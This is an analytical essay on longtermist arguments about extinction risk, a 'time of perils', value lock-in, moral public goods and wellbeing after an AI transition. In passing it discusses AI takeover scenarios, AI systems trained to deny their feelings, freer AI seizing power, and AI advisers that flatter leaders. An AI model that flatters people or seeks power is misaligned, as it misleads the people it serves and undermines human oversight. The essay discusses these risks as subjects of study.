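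### A dangerous period that ends

Thorstad found that the best way to rescue the case for preventing extinction is to assume a time of perils. Suppose that the risk is *r* for *N* centuries, counting this one, and then falls to *q* for good. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* now adds

*f* × *v* × [1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>] + *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)<sup>*N* − 1</sup> × *v* × (1 − *q*)/*q*

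The term before the plus sign is the gain within the dangerous period, which is never more than *f* × *v*. The term after it is the gain from the safe future, which equals the extra chance of surviving this century, *f* × *r*, times the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries, times the value of the safe future.

The table gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk when the risk is 20% in each dangerous century.

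| Later risk per century | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 27*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

If only this century is dangerous and the risk then falls to 0.01% per century, the cut is worth about 200*v*, or 2,000 times as much as under a constant risk of 20%. If the danger lasts ten centuries, the cut is worth only about 27*v*, because humanity would have just an 11% chance of surviving them. The value also depends on the risk falling very far. If it fell from 20% to only 1% after this century, humanity could expect about a hundred more centuries instead of ten thousand, and the cut would be worth about 2*v*.

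Once the danger ends in this model, the risk is constant again, so cutting one century's risk by a tenth adds 0.1*v*. The same proportional cut is worth 2,000 times as much during a single dangerous century after which the risk falls to 0.01%. As far as extinction is concerned, this strongly supports acting before the transition. The comparison leaves out the resources each cut would require and anything people could do to make the safe centuries better.

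It also limits Thorstad's claim that pessimism weakens the case for preventing extinction. If only one century is dangerous, doubling the estimate of its risk doubles the value of cutting that risk by a tenth. If ten centuries are dangerous, the value of the same cut in the present century's risk, counting only the safe future that follows the ten, is greatest when the risk is 10% a century. Higher risks reduce that value because humanity is less likely to reach safety. Someone can therefore think it very important to act in the next few decades if she is pessimistic only about those decades, but not if she is pessimistic about the next thousand years.

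### Whether wealth would bring safety

The risk has to fall 2,000-fold, from 20% to 0.01%, and stay that low. In a comment of 2 September 2022, quoted in the EA Forum's entry on the time of perils, Shulman gave seven reasons to expect something like this. Thorstad had already published doubts about some of those reasons.

Several of Shulman's reasons depend on wealth and better technology. He expects them to protect people from every natural disaster. He also expects them to let countries that stay out of a nuclear war survive the nuclear winter, when smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. A country that could grow all its food under lamps would lose much less than one that depended on its fields.

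Leopold Aschenbrenner had built an economic model in 2020 of why richer societies might choose to be safer. *High risk, low reward* calls it one of the best arguments for a time of perils. Workers in the model either produce things to consume or produce safety, and each group becomes more productive as its technology improves. Let *C* be the output of consumer goods and *H* the output of safety. The risk is proportional to

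*C*<sup>*ε*</sup> × *H*<sup>−*β*</sup>

where *ε* and *β* measure how strongly consumption raises the risk and safety lowers it. If both equal 1, doubling consumption doubles the risk and doubling safety halves it. A society whose consumption grows tenfold while its safety output grows a hundredfold would cut its risk to a tenth.

A rich society has two reasons to shift workers towards safety. Extra consumption improves people's lives less as they get richer, so they give up less by spending on safety instead. They also have better lives to lose in a catastrophe. Aschenbrenner showed that, under a range of conditions, the risk of catastrophe rises at first and then falls towards zero if society follows the best policy. Some economists have described a similar curve for pollution, which grows as a country industrialises and shrinks once people can afford to clean it up.

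Humanity's long-run chance of survival depends on whether extinction risk keeps falling or settles at a low level. If the risk is 20% this century and halves every century after that, humanity has about a 65% chance of never going extinct, because the later risks add so little to the total. Any constant risk, however low, makes extinction practically certain in the end.

Thorstad mainly doubts the model's assumption that consumption causes the risk. The assumption is reasonable for climate change, since burning more petrol warms the planet. It is less reasonable for AI and engineered pathogens, which become more dangerous as technology advances. The same technology may also be used for both safety and harm. For example, a system that can steer an asteroid away from Earth can also steer one towards it, which is why Ord opposed research on such systems.

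He also doubts that societies will spend the right amount on safety. A country with 5% of the world's people bears most of the cost of its own precautions but receives only about 5% of the benefit, so it has an incentive to leave the work to others. Aschenbrenner acknowledged this problem. His model describes how a wise world would spend once it was rich, but the present world does not spend that way.

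Aschenbrenner later developed the argument with Trammell, the economist who had defended patient philanthropy. They argued that faster growth can lower total risk because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. This works well for state risks. If people learn to deflect asteroids in one century instead of two, they are exposed to the danger for half as long. Faster growth does not reduce a step risk, and may increase it if engineers have less time to test a system before they switch it on. Someone who thinks AI is the main danger therefore has less reason to welcome faster growth than someone who worries mostly about asteroids or nuclear war.

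### Space, wisdom and better defences

Thorstad doubts that settlements on nearby planets would help much against AI or engineered germs. On Ord's figures, complete protection from all natural disasters would remove less than a thousandth of the total risk. Settlements around distant stars might do better, because even light would take years to travel between them, which might give people years of warning. But humanity would need many thousands of years to build them. If the danger lasted that long, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth only about 0.1*v*, even if the settlements eventually made humanity safe.

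Shulman expects cheap detection and sterilisation, which would make germ warfare a solved problem instead of a lasting danger, much as clean water solved cholera in many cities. Whether this happens depends on whether it is easier to design a new germ or to block it. Rethink Priorities thinks nobody can tell from present evidence. If attack turns out to be easier, people would have to stop every attacker, and they might refuse the surveillance this required.

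Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become safer partly by becoming wiser. They thought it was in danger because its power had grown faster than its judgement, and Ord suggested that it might mature as a child does, becoming more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad objects that neither explains why this should happen soon or how it would reduce the risk so much. He takes unity as an example. Some countries already have more than 5% of the world's people, so if such a country came to care equally about everyone in the world, it would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction, an increase he considers far too small.

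The comparison is rather loose, because a twentyfold increase in motive need not produce a twentyfold fall in risk. For example, two neighbours who each care slightly more about a shared well may agree to stop poisoning it, which ends the danger. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he asks for evidence that such agreements will last. He also doubts that voters would keep a government much more patient than they are, and a ban on dangerous weapons protects the far future only if every later government maintains it.

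### Whether AI would end the danger it creates

Shulman's last two reasons, about AI that blocks hostile AI and enforces treaties, would answer this worry about later governments. The same AI could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. If this is right, the transition itself lowers the risk, and *N* is the time until superintelligence arrives.

*High risk, low reward* sets this possibility aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions about AI for a short paper. Thorstad's doubts about wealth, wisdom and space therefore do not address the reason that matters most to people who expect a Singularity, but they make the case for a time of perils depend more heavily on AI.

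A Rethink Priorities report by David Bernard lists 18 premises that this case may need. Some concern the present danger, such as the claims that people will have strong incentives to deploy advanced AI and that a safe system will be much harder to build than an unsafe one. Others concern the value of the future, including the lives of animals and digital minds, or the moral theory used to add up the value of all those lives. Bernard considers it reasonable to give the whole argument a low probability. As an illustration, if the premises were independent and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all 18 were true would be about 1 in 260,000. At 75% each, it would be 0.56%.

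These calculations make the argument look weaker than it is. Bernard warns that the premises are related and that some may not be necessary. An AI able to stop every engineered plague could probably stop a hostile AI as well, so someone who accepts one of these premises should be more inclined to accept the other. The list is also for a stronger conclusion, that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly more valuable than other good works. Only five of the 18 premises are about the fall in risk:

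- Friendly AI can deal with the other existential risks.
- It can also stop any hostile AI that people build later.
- It keeps the same aims indefinitely, through all its successors.
- No dictator, terrorist or other dangerous person ever gains control of it.
- No unknown danger appears that it cannot handle.

If these five claims were independent and each had a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be 24%. If each had a 50% chance, it would be 3%.

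The requirement that AI keep its aims forever is especially demanding. A guard who fails in only one year out of 100 is very reliable by human standards, but over a million years she would fail the civilisation that depends on her ten thousand times. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that digital systems could avoid such failures by keeping exact copies of their instructions and checking each new version against them. If so, risk could stay low, but this would be a form of lock-in, which could preserve bad rules as well as good ones.

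### A small chance of lasting safety

A donor may not need to believe that lasting safety is likely to place a high value on reducing present risk. Rendall thinks it reasonable to assign a 5% or 10% chance that something, whether AI, settlement in space or an unforeseen development, will secure humanity's long-term survival. Suppose there is a 5% chance that this is the only dangerous century and the risk then falls to 0.01%, and a 95% chance that the risk stays at 20% for ever. A 10% cut in the present risk is then worth 0.05 × 200*v* + 0.95 × 0.1*v*, or about 10*v*. Almost all of this value comes from the 5% chance, and the total is about a hundred times what the same cut would be worth under constant risk.

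Uncertainty about the risk itself has a similar effect. Rendall mentions the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thought the Stern Review had exaggerated the annual risk by at least a factor of ten. At 0.1% a year, humanity has almost no chance of lasting 10,000 years, but at 0.01% it has a 37% chance. Someone who finds the two figures equally believable should therefore give humanity about an 18% chance of lasting that long. If she averaged the two annual risks first, she would calculate a chance of about 0.4%.

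Thorstad accepts that even a one-in-a-million chance of a short time of perils followed by very low risk would, on many assumptions, make preventing extinction astronomically valuable. Those assumptions must include a safe future worth vastly more than the ones in the table, since a millionth of 200*v* is almost nothing. But he thinks his opponents have less room to discount this value than they suppose. If preventing extinction seems 10<sup>15</sup> times better than the best way of helping people now, a one-in-100,000 chance of the time of perils reduces that to 10<sup>10</sup>. Doubts about the moral theory and the possibility that the future will be bad reduce it further.

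He adds that the risk might fall for a few centuries and then rise again whenever someone invented a new weapon, which would remove most of the benefit. He also thinks the proposed pattern is very unlikely at the outset, because few quantities in nature stay moderate, rise quickly, drop almost to nothing and then remain there forever. Without a good argument for the pattern, he might give it less than one chance in a million, or even in a billion.

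That starting point seems much too low. Humanity has survived for about 2,000 centuries, so the risk per century cannot have been close to 20% for most of that time. Anyone who thinks it is 20% now already accepts that it can change a great deal, and it would be strange for it to stop changing at such a high level. Step risks are a simple reason it might rise and then fall, just as a patient's chance of dying jumps on the day of her operation and usually drops within weeks. The word "ever" is harder to defend, and Thorstad's demand for a positive argument is strongest there.

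Someone could also easily make a mistake when combining different possibilities. Suppose she gives an even chance to two worlds, one where the risk is 20% every century and one where it is 0.01% every century, including this one. Her average estimate for this century's risk is about 10%, and her average estimate for the value of surviving it is about 5,000*v*. She might multiply the two and conclude that cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 50*v*. But the risk is constant in both worlds, so the cut is worth only 0.1*v* in each.

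Reducing catastrophic risk now has large value only if the risk is high now and low later in the same world. A donor who thinks AI either will always be very dangerous or was never dangerous therefore has no special reason to hurry. She does have a special reason if she thinks AI may kill everyone when it arrives and may otherwise keep them safe.

### Other paths that the risk could take

Thorstad's models measured time in centuries and included only a few patterns of risk. In 2023, Muñoz Morán extended them for Rethink Priorities in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, measuring time in years and modeling 20 combinations of risk and value. Risk could stay constant, fall after one dangerous period, fall and then rise again in a second dangerous period, or decline steadily to a low level. The value of a year could stay the same, grow in one of three ways (each faster than the last),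 or grow quickly and then level off.

In one example, humanity has a 20% chance of going extinct over the next hundred years. After that the risk is 0.01% a year, and the universe ends after 10,000 years. Halving the risk for the next five years adds about 28.6 times the value of the present year. The gain is this large because, although the chance of surviving those five years rises by about half a percentage point, the future that follows has an expected length of about 5,000 years.

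The 20 combinations gave extremely different values for the same small cut in risk. In Rethink Priorities' comparison, if the lowest value were 17 centimetres, the highest would be the distance from London to Sydney. With one dangerous period, the value was 11 million times higher if the worth of each year grew with the cube of time than if it stayed the same. A donor's estimate may therefore depend more on her guess about how large civilisation will become than on what she knows about her project.

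Muñoz Morán also varied how long the protection lasts. A law that limits computing power for AI might last five years, until a new government repeals it, while a shield against asteroids could work for thousands of years. Longer protection could multiply an action's value by up to 30, though he doubted that projects that greatly reduce risk would often keep doing so for more than 50 years. A donor should count only the time until someone else would have done the same thing. If another charity would have funded the shield ten years later, the donor's gift provides ten years of extra protection.

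This is less of a problem for a step risk. A ten-year safeguard can be enough if the transition comes within those ten years, so people who expect superintelligence soon can reasonably support temporary measures that would be almost worthless against a danger lasting for centuries.

Dan, who commented on the post, objected to the minimum risk of 0.01% a year after the danger ends. At that rate, humanity would have less than one chance in 10<sup>43</sup> of surviving another million years, even if it had already survived two million. He suggested letting the estimated risk fall as people survive, as it does under the rule of succession that Ord had used. With no past survival to go on, the estimated chance of extinction would be one in two for the first century, then, if people kept surviving, one in three for the second and one in four for the third.

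On these assumptions, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is 1/(*n* + 1), and the expected number of centuries is infinite, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit. Muñoz Morán had found a finite value in all 20 of his combinations, but only because the risk never fell below a fixed level. He agreed that a risk that kept declining would be more realistic and hoped that others would model it. An infinite result is hardly more useful to a donor, because it comes entirely from tiny chances of extremely long futures.

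Rethink Priorities also considered the possibility that AI is only the first of several great filters, or periods in which extinction is unusually likely. A later one might come when people meet hostile aliens or have to leave a dying sun. With the report's standard figures, a second filter lowered the value of reducing today's risk by only about 25%. Altruists alive now would still have a very good reason to help humanity through the first filter, but their successors would have a similar opportunity before the second. The best chances to help would therefore not all come before the Singularity.

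## 2022 to 2026: What altruists could still change after the transition

Yudkowsky's argument leaves open how much large-scale good people could do once extreme need had ended. A safe civilisation could still turn out far worse than it might have, and altruists might be able to change that.

### Two earlier arguments

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) described a civilisation that survives and grows richer and more intelligent, but loses everything that made it worth saving. Suppose that people can copy their minds into computers and that engineers learn to split those minds into modules. An accountant living as a copy stops doing her own arithmetic because a specialist module does it more cheaply. Then she hires a module to speak for her and another to make her decisions. Anyone who insists on doing all her own thinking may enjoy it, but her competitors get more done and gradually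 replace her. The economy could end up full of efficient modules, with nobody conscious to enjoy the wealth.

In another of Bostrom's scenarios, the workers stay conscious but have no fun. People joke, dance and fall in love partly because these habits helped their ancestors reproduce. If dull, repetitive work pays better in a digital economy, minds that want nothing else will afford the most copies. The change could be quick. A population of copied minds that doubled every week would grow about a thousandfold in ten weeks, far faster than any economy. Average income would then fall until it barely covered the computing power each mind needs.

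Bostrom did not predict either outcome, since nobody had strong evidence about which minds future competition would favour. If it favoured the wrong ones, he argued, the only remedy would be a worldwide policy that changed which minds prosper, such as a limit on copying. Such a policy would require what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. Controlling competition would be an enormous task for altruists, and much of it would come after humanity had escaped extinction.

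In 2013, Paul Christiano asked whether the value of a good future would come from people pursuing their own interests in a society that works well, or from altruists deliberately trying to make the world better. An altruist today should mainly help markets and governments work if the value will come from self-interest, but should care more about what future people will value if it will come from altruism.

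Christiano expected altruists to do most of the good in the very long run. He doubted that competition would eliminate them, because someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to gather resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. Competition also favors patient people, since patient investors end up richer and people who care about the next century put more effort into shaping it. Most selfish desires concern the near future, so he thought selfishness would slowly lose influence. He also suspected that altruists would create most of the value even with only 1% of the resources, since selfish people have little reason to create large, happy populations.

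This partly answers Bostrom. The knitter loses because she spends her time knitting now, while an altruist can work as hard as any drudge and save her earnings to spend later. But the altruist's strategy fails if one generation settles the future for good before she has gained from waiting.

### How lock-in could make later altruism weak

Human regimes change because rulers die, their successors want different things and officials reinterpret the rules. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence could remove these causes. AI officials would not grow old. A regime could store copies of its values in many places, check its AI officials against them and reset any whose goals had drifted. It could also keep digital copies of its founders' minds and consult them whenever a rule was unclear. The regime would still need enough power that nobody could overthrow it.

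MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several other mechanisms in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. A dictator today needs soldiers and officials who might desert him, whereas an automated army would obey whoever controlled it. Two countries could build machines that would keep enforcing a treaty even after both regretted it. A religious believer might alter her own brain so that she could never lose her faith, then do the same to her children. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill argues that the eventual ownership of star systems would depend heavily on who owned them first, even if some were later traded.

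Suppose a regime decides in 2045 that digital minds are property and gives an AI police force permanent orders to enforce this. A campaigner born in 2150 might persuade everyone she meets that the rule is cruel and still be unable to change it. An official who had talked the regime out of it in 2044 would have done more good than all the later campaigners together.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson objects to the idea that anyone could lock in values forever, because even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. That is too far away to be much comfort to the campaigner.

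In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. Variance here measures how widely the possible outcomes spread. Most of the fall would come from causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. If he is right, about two-thirds of the variance will remain for later generations, or chance, to resolve.

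### A century of technology in a decade

Lock-in on this scale needs technology that nobody has built yet, but AI might produce it very quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. In 2025, the cost of running an AI model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If both trends continued once AI matched the whole human research workforce, AI research effort would grow 25-fold a year.

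MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that fitting a century of progress into ten years would take a 10,000-fold rise in research effort, a figure that allows for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their more cautious projection, AI research effort rises ten-billion-fold over that decade, so the projection could be a million times too high and the rise would still be large enough. Extra thinking can do little to speed up a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years, but they argue that rapid progress in fields such as mathematics and computer science could make up for slow progress elsewhere.

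People would have much less time to decide what to do with the results. If the events of the past century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought the Americans would have made a much riskier decision under a 24-hour deadline.

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the developments that matter most "grand challenges". Some threaten survival, such as an AI takeover, engineered germs and swarms of armed drones. One insect-sized drone for every person on Earth could fit in a large aircraft hangar. Other challenges affect what kind of civilisation survives: who controls the most powerful AI, who owns the resources of space, what rights digital minds have, and whether people use AI to reason better or to deceive one another.

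A sceptic might argue that alignment, getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, is the only one of these challenges that matters. If superintelligent AI is misaligned, it will take over and nobody will get to decide anything else. If it is aligned, it can solve the other problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts this argument for problems that come late and can safely be postponed. Nanotechnology and tools for reshaping human desires will probably arrive late, so preparing for them now has limited value.

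Other problems would arrive before AI could help with them. A general or a company director might use AI of only moderate ability to seize a country. The superintelligence that came later would then obey that person, so nobody else could ask it to restore the balance of power. Some chances to act also close early. Rival countries can no longer strike a fair bargain once one of them has won, and the chance to set a precedent can pass too. The last major agreement on outer space stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected new agreements by around 2027, when few officials would be thinking about who should own other stars.

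Early work can also affect how superintelligence helps people. An AI adviser that flatters a president will lead her to different decisions from one that questions her assumptions. The rules that companies write for today's AI systems may shape the rules for later systems.

These are reasons to act before the transition, but MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest postponing some decisions. Countries could agree to send no probes beyond the Solar System until they had worked out, with help from superintelligent AI, how to govern the places the probes would settle. This would leave some of the largest decisions for people to make after the transition.

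### How far a safe future might fall short

How much those decisions matter depends on how good the future would be if nobody tried to improve it. Here, *S* is the chance of survival and *F* is flourishing. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) measures *F* as a share of the value of the best feasible future, which it places at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

Suppose that survival is very likely and flourishing is low, with *S* at 95% and *F* at 5%. The expected value of the future is then 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75% of the best feasible value. Making survival certain would raise it to 5%, while making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 95%. Perfect flourishing would therefore add 361 times as much as certain survival. For any other figures, the ratio is

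*S*(1 − *F*) ÷ [*F*(1 − *S*)]

Nobody can perfect the future alone, so an altruist needs to compare small changes. On the same figures, one extra percentage point of flourishing is worth 19 times as much as one extra point of survival. Working on survival is still better if she can raise it by more than 19 times as many points as she could raise flourishing.

MacAskill also argues, crediting Trammell, that a world that only just escapes extinction probably handles its problems badly, so it is likely to have a worse future than a world that was never in danger. Saving it is therefore worth less than the average value of survival. Flourishing may also attract less effort than survival, because almost everybody has a selfish reason to avoid a catastrophe, but few people would notice that a wonderful future was only a twentieth as good as it could have been.

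The main disagreement is over whether a safe, rich and free society would fall far short of the best possible future. If a million happy planets are a million times as good as one, a paradise that never left the Solar System would achieve only a tiny fraction of the possible value. Someone who thinks such a paradise is about as good as the future could get will put *F* near 100%, which leaves altruists little to gain.

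In his 2022 book, *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put *F* below 1%. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which he wrote with Moorhouse, puts it at 5% to 10%. If survival is 80% likely, raising *F* from 1% to 10% lowers the ratio from 396 to 36.

### Whether people would come to agree

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reaching a great future to sailing to a small, distant island. The ship could still get there if the crew knew where the island was and wanted to reach it. People already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, so perhaps they will also come to agree on what the best future would be.

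Forethought gives reasons to doubt this. People with different aims want health and wealth because these help with almost anything. A woman who thinks only pleasure matters and a man who thinks people should get whatever they want will both pay for a hospital. Once everyone is healthy, she may want to create minds that live in constant bliss and have hardly any desires, but he would see little good in them.

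Superintelligent advisers could settle disputes about facts and expose bad reasoning. But people may choose advisers who share their assumptions, as politicians do now, or ignore the advice. A man buying his wife a birthday present might suspect that after a thousand years of moral reflection he would give the money to strangers instead, but he will probably still buy the present.

Even if one moral view is objectively correct, it might be so strange that people who learned it would not want to act on it. If no view is objectively correct, people who start with different values have no obvious reason to end up with the same ones.

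Great wealth might make people more generous. Most people want only so many houses, so someone a million times richer than we are could satisfy her own wants and give the rest away. But what billionaires give today is weak evidence for this. According to Forethought, they own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Future technology may also give selfish people more to buy, such as thousands of copies of themselves or whole galaxies to collect.

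These doubts also weaken Christiano's forecast. Patient people may gain influence, but they can be selfish or badly mistaken about what is good. If they are, altruists would still have much persuading and bargaining to do.

### Trade and moral public goods

Bargaining could achieve a lot even if people never agreed. Suppose most people want a comfortable society near home, while a minority wants as many happy beings as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority the other reachable galaxies, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. This deal fails if both groups want every galaxy for different purposes. Even if they found a way to use each galaxy that suited both almost perfectly, each group would get only about twice as much of what it valued as it would from an equal split.

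In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor describe a kind of trade that could gain far more. A moral public good is something many people want for moral reasons, whoever pays for it, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill hers with copies of herself, which nobody else values, or with happy civilisations, which everyone values a little. She values a galaxy of her own copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy of happy civilisations, so on her own she will choose the copies. If all million people agree to create happy civilisations instead, she gives up something worth 1,000 to her and gets a million things worth 1 each, which leaves her a thousand times better off by her own standards.

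In another of their examples, society has $100 trillion to spend and ten billion members.

| Who decides | Basic needs | Copies of themselves | The shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person controls everything | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | Nothing |
| Everyone has an equal share and decides alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| Everyone has an equal share and they coordinate | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

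Each person in this example values a dollar spent on her own copies five billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good. Coordination turns each dollar she gives to the shared good into ten billion, which is enough to change her mind. If only a billion people had a share, coordination would not change her mind.

Each person would do best if everyone else paid for the shared good and she kept her copies. Even superintelligent lawyers might struggle to write a voluntary contract that prevented this, because someone could alter her own mind to stop wanting the shared good, and then she would have no reason to sign. Governments avoid this problem by taxing people. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely among people who can vote to tax themselves.

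On this argument, people who cared only slightly about strangers could still pay for an enormous amount of good, provided they shared an aim and the aim was a good one. The result also depends on how people spend their money. If they always give a fixed share of their income to moral causes, which is one way to model how people behave today, they will not raise that share when each dollar achieves more.

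A dictator would have nobody on Earth to coordinate with. Forethought suggests that she might still fund the shared good if she believed that huge numbers of beings elsewhere reason as she does, because her decision to give would be evidence that they were giving too. This argument relies on a disputed theory of rational choice, and it would be unwise to depend on a dictator accepting it.

### Digital minds and threats from other stars

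Trade does little for those who have nothing to trade. Many groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and arguing for themselves. Chickens cannot do this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Digital minds could be in an even worse position, because a company might design them to enjoy serving and never complain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that companies will want some AI systems, such as companions, to seem to have strong feelings, and will have reasons to train others to deny having any. A system's statements about itself will therefore be poor evidence of whether it suffers.

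If digital minds can suffer, others may have to advocate for them. Even a minority could pay for their good treatment if it were cheap enough. For example, if treating digital workers well cost their owners 1% of the world's income, people who cared about this and received 2% of that income could pay the owners to do it. Legal rights would be harder to design, because giving every copy a vote would let whoever copied herself fastest decide elections. Giving AI systems more freedom might also make it easier for them to seize power, though it might give them less reason to try.

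People who care about others are also easier to threaten. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to torture many animals unless he gives her his land. If he refuses and she does it, the world is worse than if she had never made the threat. Forethought points out that if great suffering counts for more than great happiness, threats that people carry out could destroy most of the future's value even if they used only a small fraction of its resources.

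Distance would make cruelty hard to stop. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers a future in which each star system governs itself and can easily defend itself. One system could torture enormous numbers of minds, waste resources in a race to claim more, or perhaps set off a physical reaction that spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. If each of the Milky Way's hundred billion stars had a colony with a one in a billion chance of doing something like this, about a hundred colonies would. News of it might take millions of years to reach another galaxy, too late for anyone there to prevent it.

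The essay proposes sending a superintelligent guard, the nightwatchman, with every probe. It would enforce a short list of rules, remain more powerful than anyone in the colony and put a copy of itself on every probe the colony launched. This would deliberately lock in the rules, so if they were bad, or if all the guards shared a fault, the mistake would spread with the probes. Forethought would probably oppose the plan unless engineers could guarantee that the guards would enforce only those rules. People would have to decide before the first probes left, because a probe travelling at close to the speed of light would be hard to catch.

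### The case for relying on markets and democracy

Existing institutions may handle these problems better than advocates of such plans assume. Goldstein and Salib argue in *Liberalism Forever* that markets and democratic governments are the best way to manage the far future. They compare today's longtermists to Karl Marx, who saw real problems in early industrial society and predicted a crisis. Instead, wages rose and democracies built welfare states, and nobody could have planned the details.

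Goldstein and Salib respond to many of the worries about the far future. They argue that early claims to space need not last, since Rockefeller and Carnegie once had enormous advantages in oil and steel, yet their companies do not dominate world markets today. People who expect to live for thousands of years will have selfish reasons to look after the distant future. Someone who avoids unwelcome moral truths has to avoid other people too, so she will win few converts. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe lock-in as requiring an institution with "uncontested military and economic dominance". Goldstein and Salib point out that no institution has ever had this, and that elections, individual rights and the separation of powers help to prevent it.

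Democracy also gives leaders a reason to fund public goods. A dictator who has $1 billion and needs 1,000 supporters can pay each of them $1 million. A president who has the same sum but needs 50 million votes could offer each voter only $20, so she does better to build clinics everyone can use. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why this should change in the far future. They also doubt that people would lose all influence once AI did their jobs. Voters without wages would demand a share of the profits, and a state funded by taxes on privately owned AI would still need its citizens to pay them.

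The history is encouraging, but it comes from a world in which governments could overpower companies and needed human soldiers. The United States could break up Standard Oil because the company had no army, whereas a company that controlled the first superintelligence might have one. Much of the argument also assumes that society will still be liberal when advanced AI arrives. It therefore gives people a reason to protect liberal institutions through the transition, but does not show that those institutions will survive it.

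The argument also depends on what counts as welfare. Goldstein and Salib mostly judge it by whether people get what they want, so a digital servant designed to want servitude could count as doing well. They acknowledge that lock-in might be more worrying if welfare consisted of something else, such as pleasure or friendship. Without money or a vote, a servant that did want to leave would have little influence on markets or elections. They think AI systems with their own goals should have legal rights, and they suggest limiting the votes these systems could gain by copying themselves. Somebody would have to campaign for those reforms, perhaps against the systems' owners.

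The two sides may roughly agree on how good the future will be. Goldstein and Salib accept that liberalism might achieve only 10% of what is physically possible, and say it would still be the best choice if no alternative did better. In one of their examples, a small group with good morals considers seizing power. Doing so would give a 20% chance of a future half as good as the best possible one, an expected value of 10%, whereas keeping democracy would achieve 45% for certain. That is a good reason not to seize power, but democracy would still leave more than half of the possible value for reformers to pursue by legal means.

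Goldstein and Salib are right to ask how more ambitious plans would work. Ord and MacAskill have proposed a long reflection, in which a safe humanity might spend centuries working out what is good before doing anything irreversible. But an economy growing 3% a year becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years. People could hardly finish this reflection before the world changed unless somebody held back growth, and the proposal does not cover who would do that or how.

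### Which opportunities would remain

Some opportunities would end at the transition. Nobody can prevent an AI takeover that has already succeeded, or expect a fair bargain from a rival that has already won. It would also be too late to choose who controlled the first superintelligence or what it would refuse to do. These are strong reasons to act early, even if much other work remains afterwards.

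As long as institutions could still change, altruists could keep persuading people, defending minds that cannot defend themselves, and voting for moral public goods. They would also have new work, such as governing space colonies and protecting the digital minds that most need it, which may not exist yet. Some of this work would have deadlines. If probes could leave within a few years of the transition, an altruist who took a decade off to enjoy her new wealth might miss the chance to influence the rules for settling space.

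There might still be a lot of good to do, but any one person might be able to do little of it. In a population of trillions, a human campaigner would have one vote among very many, and superintelligent advocates might argue her case better than she could. But she might be vastly richer than anyone alive today. With ten billion people around each of a hundred billion stars, a galaxy could hold 10<sup>21</sup> people. Someone who owned a billionth of it could affect the lives of a trillion people, which helps explain why some donors have considered saving money to buy influence over distant galaxies.

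She would have that chance only if the transition left power and wealth widely shared. Altruists could also run out of large opportunities if people agreed on what was good and AI carried it out. MacAskill and Moorhouse's discussion of moral disagreement suggests that this is unlikely without a lot of further work. An altruist who helps keep power widely shared before the transition would therefore probably leave herself and others more opportunities to do good after it.

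## 2024 to 2026: Personal wellbeing after the large problems are solved

The second half of the original claim is that people's own wellbeing would become more important if the transition went so well that altruists ran out of large problems. In *Higher Purpose*, Yudkowsky said little about this, except that he expected people to keep caring about things such as friends, truth and art. Bostrom discussed it at length in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which he wrote as a week of fictional lectures by an older version of himself.

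### The solved world and the loss of purpose

Bostrom imagines a "solved world", in which people have built superintelligence safely and used it well. People there may still want more than they have. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *The path to utopia* (2024), he gave the example of two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. Only one can have it, but neither could get closer to it by taking a job, because machines would do the work better and more cheaply.

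In a review of Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Matthew Hammerton (2024) writes that Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. Shallow redundancy means that machines do nearly all paid work. An engineer who loses her job can still run to stay fit and study to learn Italian. Deep redundancy means that machines also make those efforts pointless, because tiny robots condition her muscles while she sleeps and an AI edits her brain so that she wakes up fluent.

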